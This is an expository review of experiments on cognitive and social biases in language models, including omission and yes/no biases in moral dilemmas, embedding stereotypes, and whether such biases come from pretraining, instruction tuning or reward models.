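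They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas, had GPT-5 write the paired versions, and had GPT-4.1-mini answer them in the role of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian, a Kantian and a follower of Aristotle. They kept a dilemma only if at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other the opposite. Eight models showed omission bias in an average of 30% of the selected dilemmas, compared with 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. The 30% figure therefore describes hard cases, and we should expect a much lower rate in ordinary use.

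The models' rates ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. The larger model did better in each of three families, most clearly in Llama 3.1, where the rate fell from 49% to 11%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was low partly because it often made the opposite error, answering "yes" to both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. Rates for five other models ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%.

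A model that answered by coin flip would say "no" twice in 25% of cases, so an average of 30% is not remarkable in itself. The imbalance between the two answers is better evidence, because the eight models said "yes" twice in only 6% of cases, while coin flips would also produce that result in 25%.

More seriously, "no" is always the answer that leaves things alone in OMIT, so the benchmark can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Cheung and colleagues had already found a preference for "no" in most of their models. GPT-4o, the exception in their earlier paper, also has the lowest omission rate of the 13 models in OMIT, which suggests that the word itself may affect the results. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in half of the cases, so that "yes" meant inaction, would help to separate the two preferences. No people took the test either, so OMIT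 can't show whether these models prefer inaction more than people do.

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt. The table gives their averages for the eight models.

| Instruction to the model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
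| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step halved omission bias but more than doubled action bias, so consistency rose by only eight percentage points. The two instructions that made results worse both asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model under uncertainty settles on inaction too early and then generates a justification for it. This is plausible, but one unusual result affects the averages. Stating a principle first raised omission bias in the small Llama model from 49% to 90%. Without that model, stating a principle and thinking step by step work equally well, with about 11% omission bias each.

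### Word, position and verdict

A model may answer "no" too often for several reasons. If it says "no" both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes the act, it may favour the word "no", whichever answer comes last on the page, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. An ordinary yes-no test can't separate these explanations.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them by varying each feature independently. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, run with different amounts of reasoning.

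The basic measurement is a difference. Take how often a model supports an act when support means answering "yes", and subtract how often it supports the same act when support means answering "no". The result is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for one that always says "no". Call it d₁ when "yes" comes first in the list of answers and d₂ when "no" comes first. Then

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

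word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Reversing the list reverses the effect of position but doesn't change the effect of the word. Subtracting the two results therefore isolates the effect of position, and adding them isolates the effect of the word.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had a d₁ of −0.91, the largest in the experiment. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which implies a d₂ of −0.49. The model favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, the last answer. These effects added together when "no" came last and partly cancelled when it came first.

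The word effect could still reflect a preference for rejecting things, because answering "no" also means rejecting what the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and created eight versions by varying whether the question asked about approval or opposition, whether A stood for the affirmative or the negative answer, and which answer came first. Averaging over all eight cancels the effects of letter and position. Huang calls any remaining preference for affirming or rejecting what the question proposes "verdict attachment". For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The model showed no general tendency to reject proposals, and nearly all of its apparent bias came from the form of the answer.

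GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. With no reasoning, its d₁ was −0.08, also indistinguishable from zero, so it would have passed an ordinary test. Yet its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning that it supported an act 42 percentage points more often when support was the affirmative answer than when it was the negative one. The effect also appeared with other labels and at every level of reasoning, with values from +0.16 to +0.42.

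Luna preferred to affirm, yet it didn't say "yes" too often. A pull towards the word "no" could have cancelled that preference, or the preference may appear only with neutral labels. Either way, the ordinary test ranks Sonnet 4.5 as the worst of these models and Luna as one of the best, which is badly misleading about which model's verdicts depend on what the question proposes.

The older models that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards "no", whereas Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 lean towards affirming. Neither tendency looks much like an exaggerated human trait.

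The choice of dilemmas also affects how much bias appears. Huang had each model rate the two courses of action on numerical scales, which gives a preference θ between −1 and 1, and then fitted the curve

P(support) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

Here m is the strength of the pull from the wording, added when the wording favours the act and subtracted when it opposes it, and s sets how gradually the model moves from rejection to support as θ rises. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is evenly balanced (θ = 0), it supports the act 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If it strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The same pull produces a gap of 46 points on a close call and 4 points on an easy one. Gemini 3 Flash looked nearly unbiased partly because only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it. This may also be why Lee and colleagues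 found so much more bias in the dilemmas on which their philosophers disagreed.

Reasoning helped, but unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's d₁ 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the position effect but left the word effect in place. As Luna's reasoning increased, its d₁ barely changed but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, an improvement that an ordinary test would have missed. Models also don't always reason when asked to. On its low setting, Sonnet 5 answered 99.1% of questions without reasoning. Huang's finding is less encouraging than that of Ge and colleagues, who found that reasoning models hardly responded to gain and loss wording, but the two experiments measured different things.

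To fix this, Huang let the models say in their own words what they would do and had a second model record the decision. Recording models from two different families could identify a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. The two agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored and never recorded opposite decisions. The recorded decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. The models therefore had fairly stable preferences, which the yes-no format had distorted.

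This is reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot for advice and reads the whole reply, but much less so for a company that uses a model to pass or fail thousands of items with a single word. Free text also won't remove a real preference for inaction, since a model can still recommend doing nothing. And despite the 1.35 million answers, the main results are based on only 18 dilemmas, because two about animals were excluded after some models refused to answer them.

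### Mental load

If people take mental shortcuts to save effort, they should be more biased when their minds are occupied with something else. Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, with 1,648 people who talked to a chatbot before making a choice. Some answered easy questions, such as what music they liked. Others had to compare artists whose fees and numbers of shows depended on those of artists mentioned earlier, and remember the last artist's details.

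The harder conversation seemed to strengthen two of three framing effects. Pilli and Nallur measured each effect as a difference between two proportions, using Cohen's h, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The effect of the wording rose from 0.21 to 0.73 in a choice between a safe and a risky plan, and from 0.23 to 0.57 in a choice between public transport and a car. It fell from 0.29 to 0.14 in a choice of restaurant, where the distance was given in either miles or minutes.

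The harder conversation did not reliably affect status quo bias, the preference for whatever is already in place. In one problem, people divided a road safety budget between cars and highways. After an easy conversation, 51% chose a 60/40 split when it was the current policy, and 14% chose it when the current policy was an even split. After a hard conversation, the figures were 47% and 16%.

These results also appear in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), by the same researchers, which covers only status quo bias in 1,100 people. The two papers share a preregistration and a dataset, so the 1,100 are almost certainly among the 1,648 and don't provide an independent replication.

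For the budget problem after an easy conversation, the paper on 1,100 people gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 1.15, while the larger paper gives 0.60 to 0.96, half that width, for what should be the same answers. If its other intervals are also half as wide as they should be, the intervals for easy and hard conversations overlap in both of the framing problems where load seemed to matter. Earlier experiments support the idea that load strengthens framing, but this one is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

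Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each participant's age, sex and other details, together with the conversation up to the choice, and asked them to predict what that person would choose. They report that the predictions reproduced the human biases and the way load affected them. Models from the GPT-4 family matched people better than GPT-5 did. The prompts varied in how strongly they asked for human-like behaviour. The strongest told the model to be highly susceptible to framing, status quo bias and anchoring.

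The model in this experiment only had to predict a person's choice, and the transcript showed that the person had just done demanding arithmetic about concert fees. A psychologist who read the transcript could predict a stronger framing effect without feeling any strain. A language model doesn't get tired, and arithmetic doesn't occupy its mind as it does a person's, but the model could have learned to make the same prediction from its training data. The long conversation may also have disturbed the model's processing in a way that happened to resemble human overload.

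Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing a model the hard conversation and asking it to predict the choice of someone who had not taken part in it. The extra bias should disappear if the model is using what it has learned about tired people, and remain if the conversation disturbs its processing. Until someone tries this, the studies are evidence that models can simulate an effect of mental load, but not that they are subject to it.

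### A preference for machine-written text

Researchers have tested models for a bias that people would have little reason to share, a preference for options described by a language model. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) used the design of experiments on hiring discrimination. They had models choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the option with the machine-written description.

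Machine-written descriptions may be better, in which case choosing them is not a bias, so Laurito and colleagues asked people to make similar choices. The models preferred machine-written descriptions more strongly than people did. This preference may differ from the human habit of favouring one's own group, because a model can favour a text without recognising who wrote it. It may respond well to the style that its training made more frequent. Either way, a person who writes a job application unaided could lose out to someone who used a chatbot.

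### Problems with the comparison

Models may be recalling these tests, as with the famous framing problems. A model that answers "five cents" may have read the solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle, and one that makes the classic mistake may have read a description of people's usual answer. Contamination can therefore hide a bias or create one. Huang accepts that the models had probably seen some of the dilemmas. This matters most for claims that models are more or less biased than people. The word and position effects are less affected, since a model has read the same dilemma whichever answer comes first. Cheung and colleagues reduced the problem by adapting less famous dilemmas from Reddit, although Reddit posts are also common in training data.

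Giving people and models the same wording doesn't guarantee an equivalent test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements cannot stand. That seems right for studies that used a single format, but it wouldn't apply to an experiment that deliberately varies the format, as Huang's does.

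*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales that people had received, and checked separately for the effects of order and labels. Using the same format makes the comparison direct, but if a label influences a model and not a person, the two have in effect answered different questions. The models sometimes replied that, as AI systems, they had no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to pick one of the options. An answer given under that pressure may not mean the same as one a person gives freely.

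The norm behind a test may also be open to dispute. In *Cognitive bias in large language models* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues for cautious optimism. He accepts that models have some genuine biases, which developers should try to reduce, but doubts that bias is as widespread as the test results suggest. The argument about roses shows why, since outside a logic lesson it is usually sensible to let what you know about the world affect how far you trust an argument. A model that does so is wrong only because the instructions asked about validity alone. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that anyone correcting a model has to decide which biases to keep, since people rely on many of them successfully.

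Omission bias is open to the same objection. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and some moral philosophers defend that view. A driver who thinks the deer's fate is not theirs to decide could refuse to ask the friend to kill it and also refuse to stop the friend from killing it. OMIT would count those answers as biased, because its scoring requires a consistent person to prefer one outcome to the other. Lee and colleagues do say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better.

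The yes-no effects are the clearest errors in this research, because no moral theory recommends changing a verdict when the text ends with the word "no". They are also among the least human. Omission bias is much more human, but it is harder to show that it is an error.

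## Experiments on training data

A test on a finished chatbot can't show which stage of training produced an error. The easiest way to isolate the effect of the corpus is to study a system trained only on text, without instruction tuning or human ratings.

A word embedding program reads a corpus and gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, so that words found in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" get similar vectors because both tend to appear near "hospital" and "patient". GloVe, a widely used program, counted how often words occurred near each other in about 840 billion words of web text and used the counts to produce a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million words.

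Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, gave these vectors a version of the Implicit Association Test. In the human test, people label words as fast as they can. They are much quicker when they have to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than when they have to do the reverse, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how closely people associate the ideas. Vectors have no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant words, the association is

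s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over B)

To compare flowers (X) with insects (Y), they calculated

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

If flowers averaged 0.08, insects averaged −0.07 and the standard deviation was 0.10, d would be 1.5. It cannot exceed 2.

Caliskan and colleagues tested word embeddings for eight associations found in people and reproduced all eight. The effect size for flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the human experiment. For European American and African American names with the same pleasant and unpleasant words, it was 1.41 (1.17 in people). For male and female names with words about careers and families, it was 1.81 (0.72 in people). They also tested names from a field experiment in which employers were 50% more likely to offer interviews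 to applicants with European American names. The European American names were again closer to pleasant words.

The human figure depends on how much people vary and the vector figure on how much words vary, so 1.81 and 0.72 don't show that the web is more sexist than people are. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), likens the vector figure to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, which can't show how the writers differed. The measure is also purely relative. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that in the age test, young and old people's names were both closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and the young names were closer still.

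Some of the associations are accurate. Across 50 occupations, how strongly a job title was associated with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. A vector that reflects employment statistics doesn't violate any norm of probability, but it leads to bias when a system uses it where sex should make no difference, such as in ranking two applicants with the same record.

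This is strong evidence of inheritance, because GloVe learned only from text, and a different corpus and embedding method gave similar results. But the learning method also affected how strong the associations were. They are much weaker in raw counts of which words occur together, and compressing the counts into 300 numbers amplifies them. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) mentions a similar effect in image labelling, where trained models showed more gender bias than their training datasets.

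Stereotypes are also an easy case because an association between two words can exist in the statistics of a corpus without anyone reasoning badly. Anchoring and framing are changes in how someone responds to a problem, so nobody could find them by measuring the angle between two word vectors.

### Chatbots that pass the usual tests

Developers train chatbots not to express prejudice, and this seems to work on direct tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions that a person could answer only by relying on a stereotype. In 98% of cases, it correctly replied that it had too little information.

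Bai and colleagues then tried an indirect test modelled on the one for people. The prompt, quoted in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), lists words such as "home", "wedding" and "management" and asks the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. When the choice was between "white" and "black", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. It was less extreme about school subjects, pairing physics and engineering with "boy" but biology and chemistry with "girl". Across 33,000 prompts, eight chatbots showed on average 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, and larger models tended to show them more strongly.

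The associations also appeared in decisions. In one test, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 was more likely to assign the weddings workshop to Julia. The decisions were less biased than the word lists, partly because they varied more. Models refused about 20% of the decision questions but none of the word lists, which suggests their training had not taught them to treat the lists as sensitive.

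A score of eight out of eight probably exaggerates the strength of the association. The model has to make a choice for every word, so even a slight leaning can decide each one. Once it has put "white" after a few pleasant words, it is also most likely to continue the pattern. Bai and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't show directly where the associations came from. The training corpus is still the most likely source, because the results resemble those from word embeddings and developers had tried to train such stereotypes out.

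Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new stereotypes as they try out options, in addition to those they learn from training data. If so, removing stereotypes from the training data would not be enough to prevent them.

### Before and after instruction tuning

The evidence on errors of judgement is harder to interpret. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases.

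The first was the certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes. People choosing between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000 tend to go for the larger prize. When they choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000, they tend to take the guaranteed money. The second choice only multiplies both chances by four, so someone who weighs prizes by their probabilities should choose the same way both times.

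The second was the decoy effect. Suppose a shop sells a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one. If it adds a third phone that costs more than the better one but isn't as good, more people buy the better one, even though the new phone gives them no reason to.

The third was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, as in the one about roses. The score is the share of correct answers when everyday knowledge points to the right answer, minus the share for arguments about made-up things such as "zints" and "thades".

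The table gives the scores for the certainty effect and belief bias before and after tuning. A positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans. The OLMo scores come from the later study by Itzhak and colleagues (2025).

| Base model → tuned model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
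| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| OLMo → OLMo-SFT | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

The base models score close to zero. In the first three families, every score rises after tuning, although the rise in T5's certainty effect is not statistically significant.

OLMo is different. After tuning, when arguments were about real things, it accepted valid ones less often and rejected invalid ones more often. Both changes could come from a tendency to answer "invalid" whenever an argument mentions real objects. If so, OLMo's 0.53 reflects something closer to the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas, not belief bias.

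In the decoy experiments, tuning raised T5's score from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product, but lowered it from 0.02 to −0.18 when the decoy favoured the more expensive one. Without a decoy, Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time, so a decoy could barely increase that share. Instead, the model sometimes chose the decoy, which was worse than the product it had been choosing. In people, a decoy shifts choices towards the product that is better than it, so Flan-T5's error is not a stronger version of the human bias.

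The base models may have scored near zero because they had no bias, or because they did not understand the questions. A model has to recognise that $3,000 is certain before it can favour that option for its certainty. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. In the belief test, the GPT models that reasoned more accurately were also more biased, until GPT-4 improved on both.

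Itzhak and colleagues tried to test the base models fairly. They compared the probabilities that a base model assigned to each possible answer, instead of having it write one, and corrected for how likely each answer was to follow the word "Answer:" regardless of the question. They also gave the models a few unrelated examples of the format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. The base models' scores stayed low, except for Mistral's certainty effect, which rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's 0.29 without examples. The base Mistral model probably already had this bias, but showed it only when given examples of preference questions.

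### Swapping the instruction data

A bias that appears after tuning could come from the instruction data or from what the base model had already learned. In 2025, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate these two sources by swapping instruction data between two models, a method they called cross-tuning.

The researchers used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data and methods are public. OLMo's usual instruction data is Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations, while T5's is Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on each dataset separately, using three random seeds per pairing, which produced 12 tuned models. The seeds change details such as the order of the examples.

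To save money, the researchers trained a relatively small number of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. They checked that this reduced training achieved at least 85% of the original tuning's improvement on a general knowledge test.

They then measured 32 biases in each model. Thirty came from the tests by Malberg and colleagues, and the other two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. Each model's 32 scores form its bias vector. Models tuned on the same data should have similar vectors if the instruction data determine the biases, while models with the same base should have similar vectors if pretraining determines them.

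The researchers compared these groupings with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group, and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a grouping is the average over all the models. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base (1.183 against 1.327), while models with the same instruction data were only about 4% closer (1.235 against 1.282). A more detailed comparison used up to 200 scenarios per bias, giving vectors of 6,000 numbers, and scored 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data. When an algorithm divided these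 longer vectors into two groups without being given the models' identities, the groups matched the base models with only two exceptions.

Other groups had built six models by tuning all the weights of Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. These models also grouped by base model rather than by instruction data.

### Does pretraining dominate?

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main cause of cognitive biases in language models. This goes well beyond their experiment, which shows that the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between these instruction sets.

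A silhouette of 0.104 is low in absolute terms. Much of the variation came from the random seed rather than the base model or the instruction data. Three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, differing only in seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, so one was biased towards the existing option and the other two towards change.

The pattern also differed between biases. Framing scores split by base model, with all six models built on OLMo scoring at least 0.32 and all six built on T5 scoring 0.29 or less. Loss aversion scores split by instruction data, with the six models tuned on Tulu-2 scoring between 0.02 and 0.31 and the six tuned on Flan between −0.16 and 0.01. For a single bias, a split with no overlap would happen by chance about once in 460 times, so the chance of finding at least one among 32 biases is roughly 7%. The loss aversion result could therefore be a coincidence,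 but it is a good reason not to assume that all biases have the same source.

The retrained models did not have full tuning, so the experiment may have understated the influence of the instruction data. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias and 0.86 for status-quo bias, while its three retrained versions averaged 0.19 for each. Across all the biases, the retrained models' average scores correlated with the original's at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues say that this largely preserves the original patterns, but these correlations account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation. Even the framing result is less secure than it looks, because the original Flan-T5 scored 0.44, higher than the original tuned OLMo at 0.35. The Llama and Mistral results partly address the problem because those models had full tuning, but there are only six of them.

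A larger problem for the inheritance claim is that "pretraining" covers more than the corpus. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size and architecture. OLMo learned to predict the next word, while T5 learned to fill in gaps in a passage. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to framing. Llama2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, so architecture is a less likely explanation for the difference between them. But their developers have not published the corpora, so outsiders can't trace the difference to particular text. Itzhak and colleagues accept that they have not identified the mechanism, and list the content of the corpus, filtering and the way text is split into pieces as possible causes.

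### How both results can hold

The two studies' findings seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. The 2023 study compared tuned models with their base models and found the tuned ones more biased. The 2025 study, which found that biases come mainly from pretraining, compared models tuned on different sets of instruction data, so its main comparison included no untuned models.

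A base model may contain tendencies that show in its answers only after tuning teaches it to make choices. If most instruction sets bring out roughly the same tendencies, those tendencies must depend mainly on the base model, even though tuning is needed for them to show. Itzhak and colleagues call such a tendency a latent bias. They also cite work in which 1,000 good examples, too few to teach strong capabilities from scratch, were enough to bring them out in a base model.

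This could also explain why Cheung and colleagues found strong moral biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but none in its base model. Human ratings could equally be the source of those biases, and the experiments with Tulu-2 and Flan don't test the effect of ratings. Even biases introduced through ratings could still have an earlier source, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models can inherit values from the base model they start from.

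The weakness of the latent-bias explanation is that it can fit almost any result, since any bias that appears after tuning can be said to have been there all along. Mistral's certainty effect is good evidence because it appeared in the base model without any tuning. Another test would be to tune a base model only on unrelated tasks, such as translation, and then measure its biases. If a certainty effect appeared, it would be hard to attribute to the instruction data.

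A bias can come from pretraining without resembling a human one. The three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 averaged −0.55 for the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own, so on average they showed the reverse of the human bias. If this reversal came from the corpus, the models did not simply copy the human bias. Cross-tuning examines the training stage at which a bias appears, but not whether the bias resembles a human one.

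### Reading about a bias

A training corpus contains biased writing and a large scientific literature about bias. A careful reader would take that literature as a warning. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether language models instead reproduce the biases it describes.

Researchers first told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same. They added that people preferred, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery, with equal chances of winning 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and a safe amount in one currency. They took the safe amount more often when it was in the currency people preferred. The gap was 37.5 percentage points when the safe amount was 10, and 17 points when it was 5, half the lottery's value.

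Copying people's preference for Tenits may be sensible, because they could have an unstated reason for it. In the second study, the prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal, so their choices were no evidence of such a reason. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In its written answers, GPT-4o interpreted these choices as a preference for Tenits every time. A hurried person might make the same mistake, but no people took this test.

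The remaining studies concerned loss aversion. The models could accept or reject each of a series of coin tosses, which all offered a gain of $6 but had different possible losses. Yechiam and Tarabeih summarised the answers with a number, λ, which is 1 when losses and gains have equal weight and higher when losses count for more. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5, its λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

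In one study, the prompt described an invented experiment. Qwen's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was about 1.74 when most people in that experiment avoided losses, and about 0.94 when most took the gamble even if the possible loss equalled the gain. GPT-4o moved in the same direction, but by less. The number of participants in the invented experiment, either 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference, although a small sample is much weaker evidence about people in general.

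Finally, the models received real abstracts. The first, from a review of 150 studies, put human loss aversion at 1.96, meaning that people gave losses almost twice the weight of gains. The second reported almost no loss aversion in people. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the first abstract, 1.04 after the second and 1.09 with no abstract. Qwen's λ varied much less, from 1.17 after the first to 1.05 after the second. When GPT-4o was given the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 for the first and 1.08 for the second.

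Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which papers about a bias cause models to show it. But their prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". A model that has to decide about a gamble using only a summary of how people gamble might reasonably answer as those people would, so GPT-4o was to some extent following instructions. The currency studies had no such instruction, which makes them better evidence of copying.

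All these studies test copying from a prompt, in models that are now old, rather than learning from a corpus. GPT-4o's result without an abstract is better evidence about the corpus. Loss aversion is among the best-known findings in behavioural economics, so the model's training data must have included many descriptions of it, yet GPT-4o showed little loss aversion (λ = 1.09). This suggests that descriptions of a bias in the training data are not enough to produce it. Later training may have suppressed a stronger tendency, but nothing in these experiments indicates that it did.

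### Changing the corpus itself

The most direct test of inheritance would be to pretrain the same model on two different corpora, tune both versions in the same way and compare their biases. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but rejected it as too expensive. A smaller model would be cheaper, but it might not understand the questions, and its bias scores would then be near zero whatever its training data. Researchers could also continue pretraining an existing base model on edited text, although the new text would have to outweigh the effects of the original training data.

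*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that editing the training data changed how a model responded to a cue, but the experiment was about accuracy rather than cognitive bias.

Framing would be a good bias to test first, because it depended so strongly on the base model in cross-tuning. The models built on OLMo averaged about 0.5 and those built on T5 about 0.1. Researchers could train a model with T5's design on OLMo's public corpus and then tune it on Flan. If the training text is responsible for the difference, the new model should score about 0.5. If it scores about 0.1, the cause is more likely to be T5's architecture or its training task of filling in gaps.

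## Experiments on rewards and human ratings

A flaw in the score used for reinforcement learning can produce a flaw in the chatbot, regardless of what the training corpus contained. The score may be wrong because the reward model kept tendencies from the language model it was built on, because the raters were biased, or because the score measures something other than what the designers wanted.

### Freedom and love

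Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to output a score instead of a word. Christian and colleagues investigated how much of the original model remains after this retraining. They studied ten reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard, four built on Google's Gemma models and six on Meta's Llama models.

In earlier work, the team used reward models to score every item in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The highest-scoring answers were variants of "Love" for a Gemma-based model and variants of "Freedom" for a Llama-based one, though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

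To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers took a list of words that psychologists associate with individual goals, such as "success", or with relationships, such as "friends". They had the models score these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked the goal words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked the relationship words lower. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models were not just favouring certain words regardless of the question.

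These differences are relative, because both Llama-based and Gemma-based models had more words about relationships than about goals among their ten top-scoring words. The averages were 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models, and 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

The difference was already there before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that one small Gemma model and one small Llama model gave to 82 of the nouns, they found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions and in the base models. They then compared the two families across the whole shared vocabulary. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score is

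½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The second factor, the difference in log-probability, comes from inverting the reward formula and represents the reward needed to turn one model into the other. The first factor discounts words that neither model is likely to say. A word that rises from 5% to 40% scores about 0.47, while a code fragment that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores about 0.000003. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

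Existing reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In further runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured relationships even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both after about 100,000 comparisons. A gap also remained in reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group's method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

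Preferring freedom to love violates no norm, so this is not a cognitive bias, but the experiment shows a route by which biases could be inherited. Raters have probably seldom compared answers to questions like this one, and where their choices don't determine a preference, it seems to come from the original language model. Such a preference is inherited from pretraining, but not obviously from people in general, since Llama and Gemma both learned from human writing and ended up with different preferences. The difference could come from the selection of text or the design of the models, as could the biases that Itzhak and colleagues traced to the base model.

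The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers. The reward models trained for the experiment were small, with two to three billion parameters, but existing reward models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same split. Christian and colleagues expect the split to affect chatbots trained on these scores. They infer this from the top-scoring words and did not train such chatbots.

### A taste for familiar wording

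Collecting more comparisons helps when the raters' choices are sound and the reward model has seen too few of them, but not when the raters themselves are biased. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text, and that this preference, which they call typicality bias, makes chatbots repeat themselves, for example by telling the same joke each time a user asks for one.

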